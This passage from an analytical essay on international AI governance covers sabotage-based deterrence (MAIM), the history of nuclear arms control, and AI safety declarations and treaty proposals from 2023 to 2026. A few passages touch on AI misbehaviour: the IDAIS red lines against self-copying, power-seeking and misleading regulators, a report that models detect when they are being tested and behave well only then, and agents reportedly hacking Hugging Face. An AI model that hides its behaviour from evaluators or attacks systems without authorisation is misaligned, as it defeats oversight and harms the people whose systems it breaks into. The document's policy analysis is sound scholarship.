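Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a state, holding back is worth 0, and an attempt that ends in sabotage costs *L*. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − *pL*. The threat deters only if

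*p* > 10 / (10 + *L*).

When *L* is 0, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, the threat cannot work because sabotage would have to succeed more than 100 percent of the time. The success rate must exceed 91 percent when *L* is 1, and 50 percent when *L* is 10. A state can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening to do more damage, for example to targets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis warns that such punishment is much more likely to escalate than an attack limited to the project.

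Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that *L* isn't zero. A state that pursues superintelligence regardless would face repeated escalation, pay to protect its data centres, and show everyone that it meant to dominate them. A state that complied could keep its ordinary AI industry, which an attack might destroy. This answer is good for governments that value what they already have, but weaker for a government that thinks its rival is about to win, since holding back is then worth much less than 0 to it.

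### The risk of preventive attack

A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Preventive war is much harder to justify because the danger may never arrive. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage under MAIM as pre-emption because they see a rival close to superintelligence as an imminent threat to survival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war and doubts that it is credible. Whether sabotage would be pre-emptive or preventive depends on how close the rival is to superintelligence and what it would do with it, and a government would have to guess at both.

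In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states could be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Their framework identifies the variables that shape the pressure to attack. Like Mueller in the earlier RAND collection, they stress leaders' beliefs about AI.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the RAND version of their work in his newsletter Import AI and saw an awkward choice for experts. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed is hard to defend. The same finding is a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney list a shared understanding of the danger among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and MAIM doesn't have it yet. Spreading that understanding would make the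 threat more believable, but it could also persuade a frightened government to attack before its rival has crossed any line.

Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to this kind of premature attack. They also call the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They say that any race to superintelligence risks a mistaken attack, and that agreed responses and inspections would reduce that risk. They also expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

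"Superintelligence Strategy" correctly argues that MAIM doesn't create states' fear of their rivals' AI projects. But if governments announce that some kinds of AI research warrant an attack, they also make an attack easier to justify at home. Whether MAIM makes war more or less likely therefore depends on how much of it governments adopt. Inspections and regular talks should usually reduce the risk, while a threat to bomb data centres, without those measures, could increase it.

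Fear of the consequences may also stop states from carrying out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change as officials grasp the danger. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so data centres are no longer off limits in war. However, neither country has nuclear weapons, and the attacks came during an existing conflict, so they are weak evidence of whether China would strike the United States in peacetime.

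Delaney later gave a rough probability for each step. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and because the second step requires actual attacks, they leave out the case where the threat is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out, which would be MAIM's greatest success.

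### Resilience instead of vulnerability

MAIM depends on rivals being able to disrupt each other's AI projects, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI development in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Researchers at RAND have since proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting the country's technological progress. Their proposal draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

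Resilience can reduce the temptation to attack, because there is less point in striking something that will survive. It can also reduce a state's fear of falling behind, if the state is confident that it could withstand a rival's temporary lead. But if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, protecting a project gives rivals more reason to attack it early, as Katzke and Futerman warned. The dispute over how to protect data centres therefore depends on whether superintelligence would give that advantage, which Fearon questioned. Resilience is a safe choice if he is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, but not if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about dominance.

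### Would a balance of threats be security?

Even if MAIM worked, it would provide only part of international security. It could prevent one state from dominating the rest and discourage the research most likely to lead to a loss of human control, which would also benefit countries that took no part in it. But only states able to sabotage a superpower's project could enforce the arrangement, so all other countries would depend on those states to judge correctly when to use force. If an attack started a nuclear war, it would harm even countries with no AI programme.

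Wolfers distinguished between the absence of threats and the absence of fear. Under MAIM, fear remains by design, because each government must keep believing that its rival would attack. Ten years without an attack could mean that both sides have learned to manage the danger, or that neither has yet been sure enough of what it saw to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope the balance of threats will prevent destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify. They argue that wary rivals would never accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to build one. This is the most attractive version of the proposal, because inspections could make each side safer without either having to guess what the other is doing. It still has to overcome Abecassis's objection that the threat depends on inspections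 that would only come later.

In Delaney's comparison, the value of a successful standoff also depends on whether researchers use the delay to learn how to control superintelligence. Someone who thinks control is almost impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of strikes to get one. People who think control is fairly easy, or that a nuclear war would be nearly as bad as losing control, should be much less willing to take that risk. MAIM offers a way to stop a rival's project, but the states that stop it will still need to agree on when it is safe to continue.

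## Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The great powers came to rely on nuclear deterrence, the model for MAIM, after they failed to put the atomic bomb under joint control. In 1945 and 1946 many scientists and officials described the bomb as a danger to everyone. The United States, then the only country that had it, offered to give it up on certain conditions. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads. Critics of the asset framing cite this history as a warning about what happens when rivals turn a shared danger into a national weapon.

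### A danger to everyone

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. He expected an arms race otherwise. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, and the test still surprised most American planners.

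After Hiroshima, the idea of international control of atomic energy became respectable. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for "international action" to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, had been a hawk but came to favor cooperation when he found the bomb wasn't helping him in talks with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

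Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why such radical proposals were taken seriously. People expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and the war they had just lived through made ordinary politics look like a failure. Governments were already creating new institutions such as the UN. Atomic scientists, who had suddenly become famous, organized and campaigned for control.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the new commission, spoke in the same terms in June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", where "quick" means living. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* quotes this line as a plea on behalf of humanity. The plan Baruch then presented protected American interests more than his language suggests.

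### Three plans for control

Baruch had started from a more generous plan. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its expert consultants, and the committee finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March. It held that inspections alone would never be enough, since much of the work of making fuel for a power plant is also a step towards making a bomb. An international Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the uranium mines, the refineries and every other activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants, using "denatured" fuel that supposedly couldn't go into a weapon. (This turned out to be technically impossible.)

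The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would have a large head start. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, but only once the Authority existed.

Baruch kept the Authority and changed much of the rest. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with his own plan.

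| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Create the Authority, after which the United States transfers its bombs in phases | Survey Soviet resources | Destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous work | The Authority, including all mining and refining | The Authority, but private companies mine and refine | Individual states, with two UN committees to share information and check compliance |
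| What happens to a cheat | Other countries have plants of their own to fall back on | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Punishment under the country's own laws, and the Security Council veto still applies |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start, while the United States could have pulled out later after giving up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it had much reason to trust that nobody else was building any. Each government asked the other to go first and risk the outcome that Jervis thought states fear most, which is holding back while the other side races.

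Baruch was probably wrong to fight hardest over the Security Council veto. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and a country willing to fight wouldn't need the Council's permission.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to establish international control of nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. In February and March 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, American officials had given up on international control and were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same while trying to learn about the American programme. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout. When the Baruch Plan came to a vote in December, ten countries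 supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that does the same. This conclusion counts against Aschenbrenner's settlement, in which China accepts safety rules after it has lost.

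Still, a fairer plan might have failed too. Matthew Rendall, who led the paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, writes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the case for control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, the talks of 1946 are weak evidence of what two governments could achieve if both took a shared danger seriously, and better evidence that leaders can claim to take one seriously when they don't.

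### Treaties, near misses and luck

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki, which many scholars attribute partly to a taboo against using them.

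These successes were limited. A 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests has not entered into force, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. So the treaty reduced the danger without requiring either superpower to give up its nuclear weapons.

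The world has also come close to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In 1979 a training exercise got into American warning computers and looked like a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported missiles coming from the United States, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the alarm was false. An optimist can say that people caught the error each time, but a different officer might not have. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, though skeptical of nuclear alarmism, admits that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

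Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war can become large over a century. Suppose the risk is a constant 1 percent a year and the years are independent. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 100 years is then 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one nuclear war is about 63 percent.

The yearly risk of 1 percent is an assumption that the historical record can't confirm. The world has gone 77 years without nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb. The chance of that was about 46 percent if the yearly risk was 1 percent and 93 percent if it was 0.1 percent, so the record is compatible with either. At a yearly risk of 5 percent, the chance would have been about 2 percent. The difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent matters a great deal, because the risk over a century is about 63 percent at the higher rate and less than 10 percent at the lower one.

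The assumption of a constant rate matters less than uncertainty about the rate. Ten years at 5 percent followed by ninety at 0.5 percent also give a total risk of about 62 percent. But someone who thinks the true annual rate is equally likely to be 1.9 percent or 0.1 percent should put the risk over a century at about 47 percent, even though the average of the two rates is still 1 percent. The calculation is therefore a good argument against relying on deterrence forever, but it gives a poor estimate of when deterrence will fail.

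### How the bomb got locked in

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall considers why governments keep deterrence if it is this dangerous in the long run. He gives two reasons in his summary of the article.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can change a new technology most easily before they understand what it will do. In 1945 people did not agree that the bomb threatened all of humanity or that it required extraordinary measures. By the time most people saw the threat, governments had built alliances, armed forces and defence plans around nuclear weapons, which made them difficult to eliminate.

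Rendall calls the other reason the "tragedy of the uncommons". Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars less frequent but far worse. People alive now get most of the benefit, while future generations and other countries bear much of the expected harm. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a president faces only about a 4 percent chance of one in a four-year term. Each government can find that risk reasonable, so successive governments can keep accepting it until a nuclear war happens.

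In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall doesn't think voters reason this coldly. Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians believe nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. They think of it as far off and feel they can do nothing about it. Rendall argues that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing changes, which is true unless the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero.

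Rendall is more tentative about AI. He doubts that its danger differs from nuclear danger as sharply as people often think. Nuclear danger lasts as long as the weapons do, whereas people often expect the danger from superintelligence to end once someone has learned to control it. But making AI safe may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last. Rendall borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except that the top one kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that cares mostly about the near future may always want to climb another rung.

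The comparison works best for the Collingridge dilemma, because businesses and armed forces are already coming to depend on AI while people still disagree about its dangers. The second reason fits less well, because if superintelligence arrives within a few years, the people who took the gamble will also suffer the consequences, so they have a selfish reason to be careful.

### Sears's ten cases

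Nuclear weapons might be a special case. Nathan Sears, who had proposed making human survival the goal of security policy, compared them with other threats in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

Sears asked why great powers treat some threats to humanity as emergencies and not others. He looked for cases where macrosecuritization failed, meaning that someone with a reasonable claim to authority presented an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and proposed extraordinary action, but states didn't do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. He studied ten attempts, of which four at least partly succeeded. Those four concerned nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war). The failures concerned the international control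 of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the "climate emergency" and biodiversity loss.

Sears found that an attempt succeeds when the great powers agree that humanity is in danger and that this danger matters more than their other concerns. In his dissertation abstract, quoted in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he identifies "great power consensus or rivalry" as the central dynamic. In the failures, arguments for protecting the nation usually prevailed over arguments for protecting humanity. The bomb is the clearest example, because both governments came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons themselves.

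Some of Sears's classifications are open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union violated it by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests adding the limits on missile defences as an example of great-power cooperation. Neither change would affect the result much. Moving biological weapons to the failures leaves three successes in ten cases, and then also adding missile defences makes it four in eleven.

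A more serious problem is that the failures don't all have the same cause. Governments have been slow to cut carbon emissions largely because fossil fuels are cheap and useful, and would be slow even if no country feared another's army. The ozone hole was easier to address because industry could find substitutes for the chemicals that caused it. Only some of the ten cases can therefore show that a national-security framing prevailed over a humanity-wide one, and most of those concern nuclear weapons. The argument may also be partly circular, because great powers that agree a danger comes first have already done much of what counts as success.

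Sears finished before ChatGPT came out and before governments held their first summit on AI safety, so his verdict on AI is mostly about a period when few leaders had thought about the subject.

Some of Sears's readers doubt that the language of security is appropriate, even when the aim is to save everyone. Belfield reports that colleagues at Cambridge worried about leaders using it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Hobson and Corry (2023) also think Sears was too optimistic about what calling something a security matter can achieve.

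### "Against Aschenbrenner"

In July 2024, Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, applied Sears's findings to AI in *Against Aschenbrenner*. He argues that *Situational Awareness* frames AI as a matter of national security, as the view that prevailed in 1946 framed nuclear weapons. By his count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one is clearly about AI endangering humanity.

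Futerman mainly argues that the essay is "performative", meaning that it helps create the situation it is supposed to describe. He uses two invented countries to illustrate how much framing matters. One builds a coal plant near the border, and its smoke kills ten of the neighbor's citizens each year. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. But if the first country fires a missile that kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility, even though fewer people died.

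In his rough forecast for AI, if officials accept that national survival depends on getting superintelligence first, they will fund a crash programme and put the security agencies in charge. Scientists who worry about safety would then lose influence, as many did after the Manhattan Project, and rival governments would see the programme and start their own. Even if the United States gained a comfortable lead, its officials wouldn't want to slow down, because they would have spent years hearing that the country won't survive if it falls behind.

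The last step is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the lead for safety. Futerman points out that security establishments have often believed they were in a race when they weren't. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. An American government with a two-year lead might not know or believe that it was ahead.

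The word counts are weaker evidence. An essay can use "national security" often because its author expects governments to act on national-security grounds, and Aschenbrenner's third tenet concerns a danger to everyone. Futerman also argues that AGI may be so expensive that only a government driven by national fear would pay for it, in which case avoiding that fear would make a pause fairly easy. That argument looks less plausible now than in 2024, since private companies have kept building bigger models without a government crash programme.

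### Did the framing cause the race?

Futerman's argument depends on words having made a real difference in the nuclear case, but the early evidence is against him. The Soviet Union already had a bomb project before Hiroshima, and the working American weapon sped it up, regardless of what American officials said. Mistrust between the two governments had been growing since early 1945. Framing can also follow interest, as when Byrnes took up cooperation after threats had failed.

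Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also consider factors other than language. They conclude from the cases of nuclear weapons and climate change that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent conditions. If they are right, a better speech in 1946 would have made little difference to how policymakers treated nuclear weapons.

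But the missile gap supports Futerman. A false fear of falling behind the Soviets encouraged Americans to build more missiles, although the rivalry itself was real. Baruch's changes are a milder example, because they turned a plan designed to reassure the Soviets into one that would mostly reassure Americans. Most likely, rivalry started the nuclear arms race and national framings made it bigger and harder to stop. Sears put great-power rivalry at the center of his explanation, so his work supports this account better than the claim that words alone create races.

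The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they signed the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each could defend these agreements at home as good for its own security. This complicates Futerman's claim that national and humanity-wide stories always compete over whose interests come first.

For AI, Futerman's warning should therefore matter most when it is unclear whether a rival is racing. Telling the Soviet Union in 1950 that it was in an arms race would have changed nothing. But talk of a race might persuade a government that hasn't decided to build superintelligence to do so, as Rendall and colleagues warned about China.

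### Where bombs and AI differ

Nuclear history may also mislead because AI is a different kind of technology. The table lists the main differences identified by Zaidi and Dafoe, Futerman, and the works in Hatz's review, and how each would likely affect an agreement.

| | The bomb in the 1940s | Advanced AI | Agreement on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
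| Other uses | Uncertain | Many, throughout the economy | Harder |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Disputed and partly theoretical | Harder |
| What inspectors look for | Uranium, factories, test explosions | Software, chips, data centres | Harder, least so for hardware |
| Value of having more | Levels off | No obvious limit | Harder |
| Who already has it | One country | Nobody, if "it" means superintelligence | Easier |

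Once a country is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so two such countries can agree to stop building. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar stopping point for AI, where a better model might always bring a further advantage. But if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, such a country could still retaliate against a rival with better AI, so it would have more reason to accept a limit on its own.

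Futerman's best reason for hope is that nobody has superintelligence yet, and neither side can be certain of building it first. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb and didn't want to disarm first, while the Soviet Union didn't want to give up building its own as long as the United States had one. Agreeing not to build something is easier than agreeing who will destroy theirs first, although the United States would still have to give up whatever lead it thinks it has.

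Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, because researchers can learn from what wouldn't transfer. Several works in her review propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium. She also notes that chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect, and that there is no nuclear equivalent of posting a trained model's weights online for anyone to copy. An agreement would need more than chip controls to deal with models that had already leaked.

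Nuclear history is also evidence against relying on secrecy to protect a lead. Hatz describes Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that rival AI projects would stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He also concludes that a developer who left safety research until the last moment would have very little time for it.

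## International declarations on AI risk since 2023

In November 2023, a year after Sears finished his study, 28 countries declared that AI could cause a catastrophe. Scientists, further summits and the United Nations have since issued more statements that treat AI as a shared risk. More countries have signed the summit declarations over that time, but almost all mention of catastrophe has disappeared from them.

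### From one sentence to the Bletchley Declaration

In May 2023 a group of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among the signatories, along with several professors from Chinese universities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

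In the terms of securitization theory, the signatories named humanity as what was under threat but proposed no exceptional measures to protect it. They wanted to "open up discussion" of dangers that people found hard to raise, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Both supporters of a treaty and people who wanted America to stay ahead could sign. Amodei signed, and twenty months later he argued for chip controls to keep China behind.

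Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China but not Russia. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through misuse or loss of human control. They also called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. Each country could still classify risks according to its "national circumstances", so a government could sign the declaration and keep competing to develop advanced AI.

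The signatories also avoided military AI, the subject on which they were most divided. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses, in line with the earlier summits, according to a note to the text. Excluding military uses probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign the same text at Bletchley, but those are the uses that each fears most from the other.

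### The scientists' red lines

Scientists went further than governments. Days before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its statement, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, included a call for governments to "rein in reckless competition".

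The second dialogue, held in Beijing in March 2024, produced five limits. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
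- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The scientists also proposed that countries with inadequate AI rules lose access to global markets. No summit has proposed a penalty. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and international auditors would check each country's rules. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Hinton as a signatory, along with the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

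Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies the limits. The first limit also has a large loophole, since a company could comply while having AI design its successors, as long as staff approved and assisted each step. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they came close to the fourth limit and may have crossed it, but no institution existed to decide whether they had.

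IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, asks states to treat safety research as "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Countries could keep competing to build better AI while sharing ways to control it. Developers of the most capable models would first have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. In practice, safety research is hard to separate from competition between states, because a method that makes AI reliably follow instructions also makes it more useful to an army.

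The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. China proposed a global AI cooperation organization around the same time, as AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* reports.

In London in 2026, the scientists emphasized a different danger, the spread of AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biology, and asked states to recognize it as a common threat. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that they expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. Of the shared risks, this one requires the least of rival governments, since a state can guard its models against terrorists without slowing its AI development.

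### The turn toward security in 2025

The third summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. Its statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of 58 signatory countries, is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. The signatories, including China and India, praised the work done at Bletchley but did not repeat the warning of catastrophe. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

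The summit had grown out of concern about AI as a shared risk, but American Vice President JD Vance presented AI as a national asset. He told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. He said that the United States led in AI and intended to keep leading, that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and that countries should beware of partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

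The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, as Business Standard (2025) reported. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement did not warn of extinction, so neither country was rejecting such a warning.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He then gave the center several national-security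 tasks, including testing models for cyber and biological dangers and examining foreign AI for hidden vulnerabilities. The center would also defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

The renaming changed whom the institutes served more than what they tested. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is much the same under either name. Britain's renamed institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The larger change was the American center's job of defending companies against foreign regulation, which gave a body created to assess AI's dangers a stake in the country's commercial lead.

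### New Delhi and the United Nations

In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review commissioned by the British government. They described a growing danger from biological weapons and real cyberattacks that used AI. They also found, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports, that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. They made no policy recommendations because these were outside the report's scope, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

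Later that month India hosted the fourth summit. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 endorsing countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". On security, the endorsers recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

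The United States had rejoined the signatories, but the New Delhi Declaration placed no obligations on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, during the summit. The Indian government could endorse "welfare for all" and join a bloc in the same week because the declaration did not limit what any bloc might do.

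In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and a forum for governments. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN (2025) draft of that resolution limited both bodies to the non-military domain, the same limit the summits had set for themselves.

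The Trump administration opposed even this panel. When the UN General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, 117 countries voted in favor, including China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate".

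The panel published its first findings in July, days before delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes governments as converging on AI's promise for development, the gap in resources between countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need to cooperate on governing AI, but does not list loss of control among these points.

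### Declarations that do not bind

The simplest objection to all these documents is that they oblige almost nobody to do anything.

| Document | Who made it | What it commits them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Individual scientists and executives | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Identify, understand and as appropriate act" on risks, support joint research, and keep meeting |
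| IDAIS statements, 2023–2026 | Individual scientists and policy experts | Nothing, though they ask states for registration, audits and penalties |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Start the UN panel and Dialogue, and continue work on transparency |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nothing specific, as the initiatives it lists are voluntary |
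| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–2026 | The UN General Assembly | The panel must report every year, and governments meet again in New York in May 2027 |

The Bletchley Declaration doesn't define what would count as breaking its promises, so no government could be caught breaking them. Defenders reply that vague agreements can lead to firmer ones. The IDAIS scientists credit the first two summits with the creation of AI safety institutes, and the UN bodies endorsed at Paris now exist. But governments can rename these institutes or change their purpose when their politics change, as Britain and the United States did within two years. The declarations have produced people who study the danger and places to discuss it, but no limits on what anyone may build.

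### A draft treaty with inspectors

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft agreement that would bind its members. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until people knew how to continue safely, while keeping today's applications available.

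The draft's main limit is on the computation used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and has inspectors monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the cap.

Inspectors can't see operations, but they can count chips. Members would therefore have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was doing. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum. Sixteen of them would need

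10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

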